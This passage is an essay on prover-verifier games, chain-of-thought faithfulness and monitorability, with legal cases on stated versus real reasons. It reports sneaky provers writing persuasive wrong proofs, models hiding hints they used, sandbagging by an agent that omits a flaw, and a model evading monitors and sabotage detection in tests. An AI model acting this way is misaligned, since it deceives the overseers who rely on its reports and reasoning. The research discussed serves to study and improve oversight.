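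*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced the game for yes-or-no questions. Both players are neural networks. The verifier, which has limited abilities, is rewarded for answering correctly. The more powerful prover is rewarded whenever the verifier answers yes, even if that answer is wrong. The prover is therefore rewarded for helping the verifier when the correct answer is yes and for misleading it when the correct answer is no.

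In one experiment, a verifier had to decide whether a 10-by-10 grid of red and blue squares contained a blue plus sign. The verifier could look at only part of the grid, and a prover could tell it where to look. After training, the prover sent the coordinates of the blue plus if there was one. If there wasn't, it sent the coordinates of the patch that looked most like one, and the verifier rejected that patch.

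Anil and colleagues then froze the verifier and attacked it, either by training the prover further or by searching for messages that would make the verifier accept a wrong claim. The verifier rejected every wrong claim from the further-trained prover and about 99% of those backed by messages found through search. A second verifier, which they had trained with a fully cooperative prover, accepted every wrong claim. (They call these figures "precision", but they also report perfect recall, which is impossible with a precision of zero, so the figures are apparently the share of wrong claims rejected.) A cooperative prover never argues for wrong claims, so training with one gives the verifier no incentive to reject them.

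The outcome also depends on whether the prover or the verifier commits to a strategy first. If the prover commits first, it does best by sending messages that reveal nothing, because any difference between its messages in yes and no cases would help the verifier spot the no cases. If the verifier commits first, it does best by accepting only good proofs, and the prover then does best by supplying them. Anil and colleagues prove that when the verifier commits first, the game's equilibria are exactly the strategies that make the check complete and sound. Real training only approximates this, since both networks keep changing and neither finds a perfect strategy.

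### Helpful and sneaky solutions

Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI adapted the game to school mathematics in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. Their prover had to find the answer as well as argue for it. The prover was a model from the GPT-4 family, and the main verifier was a smaller model from the same family whose initial training used about a thousandth of the computing power. The same prover played two roles, depending on its prompt.

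| Player | What earns a high reward |
|---|---|
| Helpful prover | A right answer in a solution that the verifier scores highly |
| Sneaky prover | A wrong answer in a solution that the verifier scores highly |
| Verifier | Scoring right solutions above wrong ones |

Training went in rounds:

1. Take solutions from the provers of earlier rounds, half of them right and half wrong, and train a fresh verifier to score the right ones higher.
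2. Train the prover in both roles against that verifier.
3. Add the new solutions to the verifier's training material and start again.

A trick that fools the verifier in one round is used to train it for the next, so the sneaky prover has to find another. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) includes an example. Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. In round 1, the sneaky prover correctly calculated Shawna's age as 9, then claimed that 5 × 9 = 36. In round 3, it calculated Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 15 and her father's as 5 × 15 = 75. Both multiplications are correct, but the first uses the father's multiple for Shawna, so a reader who checked only the arithmetic would accept the answer.

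The results depended on the reward and the size of the verifier. When Kirchner and colleagues rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier, it often ended up convincing the verifier of wrong answers. When they put correctness strictly ahead of convincingness, the helpful and sneaky solutions stayed easy to tell apart by style. They suspect that the verifier then learned to recognize the style instead of the mistakes. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become harder to fool over the rounds, and one with a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power made the training unstable.

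### The legibility tax

To test whether people could check these solutions, the researchers gave 75 raters 45 seconds per solution to decide whether it was correct, and collected almost 16,000 judgments. Some solutions came from a prover trained only to get right answers. Its solutions grew longer as it solved each problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still right. According to OpenAI, raters made nearly twice as many errors on these highly optimized solutions as on less optimized ones. The helpful prover ended up much more accurate than the model before training, and its solutions were about as easy to judge.

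This result is encouraging because the reward didn't use human judgment. The game made solutions easier for a small model to check, and they became easier for people to check too. The evidence on sneaky solutions is weaker. Raters judged them less accurately in later rounds, but that finding comes from a pilot in which ten people saw the rounds in order over a month, and the researchers think practice or fatigue may have affected the results.

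The helpful prover was less accurate than the one trained only for right answers (about 60% versus 80%, according to Kim and Lee). The difference is the *legibility tax*, the accuracy a model loses when it learns to write solutions that a weaker reader can check. According to OpenAI, the game produced half the improvement of training for correctness alone, which would mean the model started at about 40%.

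The loss of accuracy can be worth accepting. Suppose an ideal verifier sorts the helpful prover's answers perfectly, so that out of 100 answers the user keeps 60 right ones and discards 40 wrong ones. The more accurate prover gives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, but the user can't tell which are which. If acting on a right answer gains 1 and acting on a wrong one loses c, the helpful prover's answers are worth 60 and the more accurate prover's are worth 80 − 20c. The checkable answers are therefore worth more whenever c is above 1, meaning that a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good. A real verifier makes mistakes, so c would have to be somewhat higher.

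### A solver and a translator

Kirchner and colleagues thought they might have overestimated the tax, because they had used the same text both to solve the problem and to justify the answer. They suggested letting one model reason in whatever way was most accurate and training another to turn the result into a readable proof. Kim and Lee built such a system in February 2026.

The researchers trained a *solver* only to get right answers, then froze it and trained a *translator*. The translator reads the problem and the solver's solution and writes a new solution for the verifier. In its ordinary role, it must end with the solver's answer, even if that answer is wrong. In its sneaky role, it must argue for a wrong answer, and the researchers give it the right one so that it can avoid that answer.

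| Model | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Original model | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Older method, with one prover | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer on 99.8% of the 1,024 test problems and got about one fewer right than the solver, so translation had almost no legibility tax in this experiment.

The experiment was small, though. The solver and translator were versions of Llama 2, a 2023 model with 7 billion parameters, the verifier was even smaller, and all the problems were school mathematics. The older method also had to write its proof without reasoning first, and Kim and Lee acknowledge that this could be another main cause of the tax. The gap between 56.9% and 22.3% therefore doesn't measure the benefit of splitting the work.

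The experiment had no human readers, so it does not show that people could check the translations. Kim and Lee observed that the translations became shorter and more structured. They also found that the sneaky translator needed more training to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first, which suggests that the verifier had improved. The verifier's accuracy matters because the translator keeps the solver's answers even when they are wrong. About 43% of its solutions end in a wrong answer, and a user depends on the verifier to reject them.

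### What the translator's reward leaves out

In its ordinary role, the translator gets a penalty if its answer differs from the solver's, and another if the verifier gives its translation a below-average score. If the score is above average, raising it further increases the reward when the solver was right and decreases it when the solver was wrong. No part of the reward depends on whether the translator's steps resemble the solver's. The verifier couldn't compare them, because it receives only the problem and the translation.

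For example, the solver might factor 8051 by trying primes in order, and the translator could still earn the full reward for a solution that uses the difference of two squares.

Many translations probably keep the solver's steps, because the translator can see the solver's text and school problems often have one obvious method. But when those steps are hard to follow, the reward favors replacing them. Even an exact copy would be only as faithful as the solver's text, which may omit whatever produced the answer. The system is built to make answers checkable, so any faithfulness in the translation is accidental. OpenAI's Lean proof of the Navier–Stokes result was also this kind of translation, since it kept the theorem but changed parts of the argument.

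When a check covers only part of a text, the rest can be badly wrong. Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026), in *Decodable but Not Faithful*, trained small models to write an explanation followed by a short claim that a program could verify. They also trained each model's internal activity during the explanation to encode the program's verdict. In a test on computer code, a simple classifier could read the verdict from that activity 98.6% of the time, and the claims were correct. But the explanations, though fluent, described unrelated algorithms. The models were tiny, so larger ones may write better explanations, but nothing in the training required the explanation to match the claim.

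### How well a strong model's text guides a weaker one

Prover-verifier games train a model to write for a weaker reader, but most reasoning models get no such training. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) measured how useful these models' reasoning is to weaker models. They collected about 84,000 reasoning traces from 12 open models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and law-school logic puzzles. They took traces that ended in a right answer, cut each one off at many points, and had a much smaller model continue from each point. They scored each of the 12 models by the smaller models' average accuracy over all the cut-off points.

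GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12 models, solving 81% of the problems, but ranked 11th as a guide. OpenReasoning-32B solved only 58% but ranked second as a guide. Across all the models, the more accurate ones tended to be slightly worse guides (a correlation of −0.39). But Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 tied for third in accuracy, at 70%, and ranked first and third as guides, so Roytburg and colleagues overstate the pattern when they write in their abstract that the highest-performing and most efficient models rank lowest. A model can evidently be both accurate and helpful to weaker readers, but training for accuracy doesn't ensure it.

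A trace that guides a reader well isn't necessarily easy to check, since a clear argument can lead a reader to a wrong answer. So the researchers also had small models judge whether whole traces were right or wrong. Some of the wrong traces were unaltered failed attempts at problems that most of the 12 models got wrong. For the others, a larger model inserted a wrong answer partway through and carried it to the end.

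On mathematics, traces from the better guides were also easier to judge: the small models raised fewer false alarms and caught more of the incorrect traces. On the logic puzzles, with inserted errors, they raised fewer false alarms but didn't catch more errors. On the science questions, the advantage disappeared once the researchers controlled for trace length, and on natural failures the better guides' traces were, if anything, harder to judge. Roytburg and colleagues suggest that a small model can recheck a step of algebra but can't work out a chemistry fact it doesn't know.

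Natural errors were also harder to catch than inserted ones in some models' traces. On mathematics, the small models scored 0.83 when checking GPT-OSS-120B's traces with inserted errors and 0.47 when checking those with natural errors. The score combines catching errors and avoiding false alarms, and a perfect score is 1. The natural errors came from harder problems, which may explain some of the drop, but a verifier trained only on inserted errors may still look more reliable than it is. All these results are correlations across a dozen models, and none of the readers were human, so they don't show that making traces better guides would make them easier to check.

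### One text for two purposes

A developer could avoid the need for a translator by rewarding the chain of thought for being easy to check, but this could make it a worse record of the computation. Suppose a model tends to pick answer B to a chemistry question when a professor recommends it. In one attempt it writes that it is following the professor, and in another it derives B from the chemistry. A reader who wants an argument will score the derivation higher, so training will make derivations more common. The professor's opinion may influence the answer as much as before, but the text will be less likely to mention it.

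*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warns that optimizing the chain of thought may make it a less faithful account of how a model reaches its decisions. Kirchner and colleagues had a similar worry about their own method. They thought any pressure on the chain of thought might limit the prover's accuracy and teach a model to hide its intentions.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, give some reason to think that one text can serve both purposes. They measured two properties of a model's reasoning:

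- Reliance: they cut the reasoning short at each point and calculated how far the probability of the model's final answer differed from its value after the full text.
- Sufficiency: they deleted the answer from the reasoning and had another model, GPT-4o-mini, work it out twice, once with the question and once without. The reasoning passed if both attempts gave the same answer.

Yu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 40 kinds of puzzle and rewarded only right answers. Reliance fell on 19 of the 40 kinds, and sufficiency fell on 17. On some matrix puzzles, the model became more accurate while its reasoning shrank to a vague plan. On puzzles where both measures ended low, training the model to answer without reasoning worked about as well. But when they added rewards for reliance and sufficiency, both measures improved, and accuracy matched that of training that rewarded only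 right answers.

So a text that a small model actually uses can also be clear to another reader, with no loss of accuracy. But a text isn't faithful just because a model relies on it, and a clear argument for a wrong answer would pass the sufficiency test, which Yu and colleagues call permissive. Their result weakens the case against rewarding the chain of thought, but reasoning could score well on both measures and still leave out the professor's influence.

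*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) goes further and argues that developers should explicitly train the chain of thought to be informative. It proposes rewarding the amount that the text reveals about the output beyond what the prompt already reveals:

information gained = H(output | prompt) − H(output | prompt, chain of thought)

Here H measures uncertainty in bits. If the prompt leaves two outputs equally likely and the chain of thought settles which one will follow, the gain is one bit. This gain is a better target than a reader's approval because it doesn't favor respectable reasons over embarrassing ones. But a chain of thought that contained only "I will answer B" would also produce the full one-bit gain. It would help someone monitoring the model, but it wouldn't explain the answer.

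### Leaving the working unrewarded

The alternative is to keep the chain of thought and the justification as separate texts. Training rewards the model only for its final answer, not for how its chain of thought reads. A translator then writes the justification and gets its reward from a verifier. A user who wants to confirm the answer reads the justification, and anyone investigating how the model reached it starts with the chain of thought.

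Keeping the chain of thought unrewarded is difficult because, as *Chain of Thought Monitorability* describes, training pressure can reach it indirectly. If human raters see the reasoning next to the answer, it may influence which answers they prefer. A developer who trains an automatic grader on those preferences passes the influence on, even if the grader sees only answers. Developers may also read the reasoning to find flaws in their training setup, fix them and train again. Over several rounds, this can favor models whose reasoning doesn't reveal such flaws.

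Leaving a model's working unrewarded doesn't make it faithful or even readable, either. Kirchner and colleagues' prover became unintelligible when it was rewarded only for its answers, and *Chain of Thought Monitorability* warns that the same could happen to reasoning models as developers scale up this kind of training. A translator can make up for unreadable working if the aim is to check the answer, but a translation rewarded for persuading a verifier is no substitute for the model's actual reasons.

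Developers already follow parts of this proposal. Yu and colleagues describe it as standard to train reasoning models with rewards that depend on automatically checked answers and not on the reasoning. Developers also separate a model's reasoning from what users see. Roytburg and colleagues had to leave GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash out of their study because the developers provide only summaries of those models' reasoning. Such a summary isn't the original record, and it isn't the separate justification that Kirchner and colleagues had in mind unless the developer has also trained it against a verifier that rejects wrong answers.

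## Decisions for which the actual reasons are needed

A justification that passes a sound check is enough to decide whether to accept one answer. People also have to decide whether to rely on the model again, whether it treated somebody fairly, and how much access to give it. The check helps less with those decisions, because they depend partly on what the model based its answer on or was trying to do.

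### Whether the model will be right on the next case

Agarwal and colleagues imagine a language model trained on medical records to predict a patient's risk of epilepsy. The model explains its prediction by citing white blood cell count and serotonin level, but the prediction actually depends on something like the number of days since the patient's last visit. The model could still predict well for a while. If one hospital asks patients with suspected seizures to come back sooner, a short gap between visits will often go with epilepsy in that hospital's records.

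Suppose the model flags a patient, and a neurologist confirms epilepsy from the patient's history and a brain recording. That settles this patient's diagnosis. It is also some evidence that the model will be right about the next patient at the same hospital, but almost no evidence that it will be right at a clinic that sees every patient once a month.

A little arithmetic shows how two models with the same record can differ. Let q be the share of cases in which the cue (here, the gap between visits) points to the right answer. Let a be the model's accuracy on those cases and b its accuracy on the rest. Then

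accuracy = qa + (1 − q)b

A model that relies only on the cue has a = 1 and b = 0. A model that ignores the cue and uses the medical evidence might have a = b = 0.95. If q is 0.95 at the first hospital, both models score 95% there. If q is 0.5 at the second hospital, the first model's accuracy falls to 50% and the other's stays at 95%. (The numbers are illustrative.)

The second hospital could learn of the problem from a faithful explanation, but it could also learn of it from a test. A tester could change the number of days in the records and see whether the predictions change, or collect patients for whom the cue points to the wrong prediction and measure b directly. But the tester has to think of the cue first, whereas a faithful explanation could reveal one that nobody suspected.

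Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, makes a similar point about language models that predict people's choices. Someone's choices between gambles might fit a dislike of risk, a dislike of losses, or a habit of attending to whatever stands out. A model can predict the choices without identifying which of these produced them. To find out, a researcher has to vary something that distinguishes these explanations, such as whether the same outcome is presented as a gain or a loss.

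In a more recent example, DeepSeek-R1 solved logic puzzles with the help of hints that it didn't mention. Anyone could check the solutions, but a reader who didn't know about the hints would overestimate how well the model solves puzzles without them.

A model's explanation can also lead people to predict its behavior wrongly. In one of Agarwal and colleagues' examples, GPT-3.5 refused to explain how to make napalm and named "produce" and "napalm" as the important words in the request. A reader would expect it to refuse any request containing those words, but it complied when the same request was part of a sentimental role-play. Agarwal and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Chen, Zhong and colleagues, in which people used a model's explanations to guess how it would answer related questions and often guessed wrong.

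Knowing the model's actual reasons matters less when someone will fully check every future answer. If the model guesses from an unreliable cue, its wrong answers will waste the checker's time but won't mislead anyone.

### Whether a refusal was fair

Suppose a bank refuses a man a loan and tells him that his debts exceed its limit of 40% of income. His payslips and statements show that they come to 46%, so the stated reason is true and anyone can check it. But if the bank's model actually rejected him because of his religion, and regularly approves other people whose debts are at 46%, the bank has wronged him even though it had a valid reason available.

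The 46% figure shows that the bank's rules allowed a refusal, but not whether the bank would have refused somebody of another religion with the same debts. To find that out, an investigator would have to compare his case with similar ones, or run the model again after changing his religion and any details that could stand in for it, such as his neighborhood.

American courts have a long-standing rule for a related problem with government agencies. The rule comes from the Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943). While the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, was reviewing plans to reorganize a company that owned utilities, the company's managers bought about 8% of its preferred shares. The final plan would convert preferred shares into common stock in a new company, with a book value well above what the managers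 had paid.

The SEC found no fraud and accepted that the managers had bought the shares openly and at a fair price. It still barred them from exchanging these shares as other shareholders could, and allowed them only their money back plus 4% interest. The SEC justified this decision by citing principles that courts had already applied to people in positions of trust.

The Supreme Court found that courts had never imposed such a ban on managers. The SEC then offered the better argument that managers control the timing of a reorganization, so their trading can be harmful even when each purchase is fair. It said it had enough experience of reorganizations to judge this. The Court accepted that the SEC had broad powers to protect investors, but refused to uphold the order on that ground because the SEC hadn't relied on it when it issued the order.

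A higher court upholds a lower court's judgment if the result is right, even if the lower court gave the wrong reason, because sending the case back would only waste time. Stack (2007) notes in *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* that the Supreme Court also regularly upholds laws on grounds that Congress didn't state. But when an agency's order depends on a policy judgment that Congress left to the agency, a court can't make that judgment if the agency hasn't.

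The SEC reconsidered, gave a new rationale and reached the same result. A lower court ruled against the new order, but the Supreme Court reversed that ruling in 1947. So the managers gained little from their first victory, but the second order rested on a judgment that the SEC had actually made.

The *Chenery* rule stops an agency from defending its decision with an after-the-fact justification, however good. But it only limits the agency to the grounds in its record, which may not be its actual reasons.

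### A good reason that wasn't the real one

In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court considered a stated reason that apparently wasn't the real one. In March 2018, Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross announced that the 2020 census would ask about citizenship. He said the Justice Department had requested the data to help it enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. The Census Bureau recommended using existing government records instead. It predicted that the question would reduce response rates among noncitizen households by 5.1%.

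The Supreme Court judged Ross's decision on its stated grounds and called it "reasonable and reasonably explained". With records alone, the Bureau would have had to estimate the citizenship of about 35 million people. Also asking the citizenship question would have reduced that number to 13.8 million. Ross had considered the risk that fewer people would respond and found the evidence inconclusive.

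But more than 12,000 pages of internal documents showed that Ross had begun working to add the question about a week after taking office, and nothing suggested that he had the Voting Rights Act in mind. His director of policy didn't know why Ross wanted the question, but saw it as his task to "find the best rationale". The director first sought a request from two immigration and security offices that don't enforce the Act. The Justice Department's civil rights division showed interest only after Ross himself contacted the Attorney General, and its letter drew heavily on material from Ross's department.

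The Court concluded that the sole stated reason "seems to have been contrived" and sent the matter back to the department. SCOTUSblog's *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) records the vote as 5–4. The Court said it wasn't holding the decision itself invalid. A citizenship question could be lawful, and the Voting Rights Act could be a good reason for one, but it apparently wasn't Ross's reason. His director of policy, like Yudkowsky's clever arguer, had to find reasons for a conclusion that had already been chosen.

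The Court kept the exception narrow by letting courts examine officials' thinking only if there is strong evidence of bad faith or improper behavior. Officials may still arrive with a policy in mind and look for support for it, and they may have other reasons that they don't state. Justice Clarence Thomas argued in dissent that the inquiry should have ended once the Court found the decision lawful and properly explained. He feared that political opponents would now accuse officials of hidden motives whenever they disliked a policy, and that courts would have to deal with endless demands for documents.

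That is a real drawback, and courts have good reason to accept it only rarely. But the majority had a strong reply, which was that agencies must give reasons so that courts and the public can scrutinize them. People can't learn why an agency acted by scrutinizing a reason that played no part in its decision.

Neither case involved AI, but an agency that had one model make a decision and another write the reasons would be giving the second model much the same task that Ross's director of policy had. The evidence in the census case came mostly from emails and other records, and the Court had blocked the plaintiffs from questioning Ross under oath. Anyone investigating a model's decision would likewise want to see its prompts and logs and test how it treats altered cases, not just read its own account.

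### The argument that justification is enough

*Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) argues that people subject to an automated decision need a justification more than an explanation. It distinguishes a *motivating* reason, which moves someone to act, from a *normative* reason, which counts in favor of the act. For example, a man who suspects he has a blood-borne disease donates blood because he knows the donation service will test for it. His motivating reason is to get tested. But he could have asked his doctor for a test without putting other patients at risk, so on balance the normative reasons were against donating.

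They think that many tools for explaining opaque models are supposed to give motivating reasons, the ones that actually led to the decision, but don't. For a refused loan, for example, a tool called LIME fits a simple formula that gives the same result for that applicant, then presents the factors in the formula, such as income and debt, as the explanation. But the formula doesn't match the model in general, and another applicant would get a different one. A justification is only supposed to give normative reasons, the ones that support the decision, so it doesn't matter that somebody wrote it afterwards.

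Babic and colleagues also point out that understanding something is neither necessary nor sufficient for trusting it. Doctors have used the painkiller paracetamol for decades although researchers still don't fully know how it works. A completely transparent organ-allocation formula, on the other hand, might be fair except that it penalizes patients who drive red sports cars, and people who learned this would trust it less.

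Babic and colleagues compare the review of an AI's decision to an appeals judge's review of a trial judge's decision. The appeals judge asks whether the stated reasons are sound, not what actually moved the trial judge, who may not know either. This fits the rule for lower courts well, but *Chenery* sets a different rule for agencies. A system that allocates kidneys or public benefits seems closer to an agency, since it applies a policy that somebody had the authority to choose. Babic and colleagues also accept in a footnote that evidence of a bribe would be relevant on appeal. A bribed judge can write a sound opinion, so this exception implies that the actual reason sometimes matters even when the stated ones are good.

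Babic and colleagues' kidney example raises the same difficulty. They describe a queue in which 50 White patients hold the first 50 places and 50 Black patients hold the next 50. The White patients are in their fifties and in poor health, while the Black patients are in their twenties and healthy. Babic and colleagues find it hard to see how this order could be justified, but suggest that someone might defend it if each place had been drawn at random.

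Nobody can confirm from the queue alone whether the draw was random. In this case the claim that it was random is also not credible, because a random draw would put all 50 White patients first only about once in 10²⁹ attempts. A rule that put the sickest patients first would produce the same split, and so would a rule that put White patients first. To tell those two rules apart, somebody would have to inspect the system or run it on patient records with the race or health changed.

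Babic and colleagues also suggest that society may want to rule out any use of race, whatever the consequences. Such a rule restricts what the system relies on, so a fair-looking outcome isn't enough to show that the system followed it.

They allow a justification to draw on the process as well as the outcomes, so none of this refutes them. But it does limit their conclusion that a justifiable model "can be trusted even if it cannot be explained". Nobody needs the model's actual reasons if the justification depends only on outcomes, such as whether the sickest patients got treatment. But a justification that depends on how the system decided requires true information about how it did so, although testing for one forbidden factor requires much less information than a full explanation.

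### Whether a doctor needs the model's reasons

Agarwal and colleagues hold that AI systems that advise doctors need faithful explanations, even if those explanations seem implausible. A doctor who knows which features the model used can judge whether they make medical sense. Agarwal and colleagues don't require faithfulness for every use. A student who asks for the value of 5! learns more from 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 than from hearing that the model had memorized the answer. They call the multiplication a plausible explanation, but it is also checkable, which is why it works for someone learning the method.

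Alex John London argued in a 2019 paper about opaque medical AI that tested accuracy matters more than explanation. Babic and colleagues, drawing on that paper, argue that people trust a drug because it has been through clinical trials and because they trust the institutions that approved it, and that knowing how it works matters much less. By the same reasoning, a hospital should ask how often a diagnostic model is right before it asks for the model's reasons.

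In the epilepsy example, Agarwal and colleagues fear that a sensible-sounding explanation will reassure the doctor, who then accepts a wrong prediction. The table varies the prediction, the explanation and the doctor's response to show what harms the patient.

| Prediction | Explanation | Doctor's response | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Unfaithful | Accepts the prediction | Right diagnosis |
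| Wrong | Unfaithful | Accepts the prediction | Wrong diagnosis |
| Wrong | Unfaithful | Orders further tests | The tests may reveal the error |
| Wrong | Faithful, and cites days since the last visit | Ignores the prediction | The patient still needs a diagnosis |
| Wrong | Faithful, and cites relevant symptoms | Accepts the prediction | Wrong diagnosis |

In both cases that end in a wrong diagnosis, the doctor accepted a wrong prediction without checking it, and in one of them the explanation was faithful. So the immediate cause of the harm is the failure to check the prediction. Agarwal and colleagues come close to saying this when they write that the harm occurs if a doctor accepts explanations "without any sanity checks". In the other case, the unfaithful explanation contributed by hiding the prediction's dependence on the appointment date. A doctor who knew about it would probably have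 ordered tests.

Babic and colleagues describe a model built at Stanford that predicts whether a patient will die within 3 to 12 months. No further test can settle whether a prediction is right, and a doctor who has to plan care now can't wait for the outcome, so the main evidence is the model's record on earlier patients. London's argument is strong here, since a good record is better evidence than an explanation that merely sounds medical.

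But the comparison with drugs is weaker for models that may have learned a local cue. Paracetamol is the same substance in every hospital, whereas the significance of the gap between visits depends on how a hospital schedules them. A trial at one hospital could therefore miss the problem, while a trial across several with different practices would probably reveal it. For a patient unlike those in the trials, the model's actual reasons may be the best available evidence of whether its trial results still apply.

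### What else the system may be trying to do

Babic and colleagues suggest that people want to know a machine's motives because they are used to judging other people by their motives. They argue that machines generally don't have readily discernible motives and are "only useful or not useful". That is reasonable for a model that ranks patients, but less convincing for an AI agent that plans over many steps and can act on other computers, because such an agent may do useful work while also pursuing a goal its users would reject.

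Suppose a company asks an agent to look for security flaws in its software. The agent lists five and demonstrates each one, and the company's engineers confirm them all. The demonstrations establish that those five flaws exist, but the engineers can't tell from them whether the agent also found a sixth and left it out. Researchers call this kind of deliberate underperformance *sandbagging*.

Developers therefore read chains of thought for signs of deception or other misbehavior. A model often works out a plan in that text before acting on it, so a plan to cheat may appear there even when the answer looks normal. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*, OpenAI has said that such monitoring helped its researchers reduce misaligned behavior in its models. *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, which OpenAI researchers co-wrote with others, described the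 opportunity to monitor models this way as fragile.

Even incomplete reasoning can be useful for this. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's report on testing the model. In the card, *monitorability* means roughly how much evidence of misbehavior the chain of thought contains.

In September 2026, OpenAI reported that this information had become scarcer. The system card for its new Astra model, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, describes a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models. Astra was less monitorable than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most output lengths. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought. In tests where OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could underperform on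 purpose without being detected and sometimes escaped detection on sabotage tasks.

OpenAI stresses that its findings about evasion come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It found no evidence that Astra hides messages inside ordinary-looking text. It also considers Astra better aligned than Sol, partly because Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks.

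The drop in flags is encouraging, but harder to interpret when monitorability has also fallen. The number of flags depends on how often a model misbehaves and how much of that misbehavior the monitor catches. Suppose a monitor catches 80% of an older model's misbehavior and only 40% of a newer one's. The newer model would get half as many flags even if it misbehaved just as often. OpenAI's monitors cover a model's actions as well as its reasoning, which should reduce this problem, and OpenAI has other evidence that Astra is better aligned. Still, a count of flags is weaker evidence about a less monitorable model.

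An admission in a chain of thought is much stronger evidence than the absence of one. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of its runs. If its chain of thought reveals 90% of those cases and never falsely indicates misbehavior, a run whose chain of thought shows nothing suspicious has about a 0.1% chance of involving misbehavior. If the chain of thought reveals only half of them, that chance is about 0.5%, even though the reader sees the same clean text.

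OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit a model's alignment beyond reading its chain of thought. How urgently a user needs them depends on what else the system can do. If a model in a sealed environment returns nothing but a Lean proof, its aims matter only if it might be exploiting a bug in the checker or misstating the theorem. But if the model can also send email and change files, a valid proof gives no evidence of what it did with that access.
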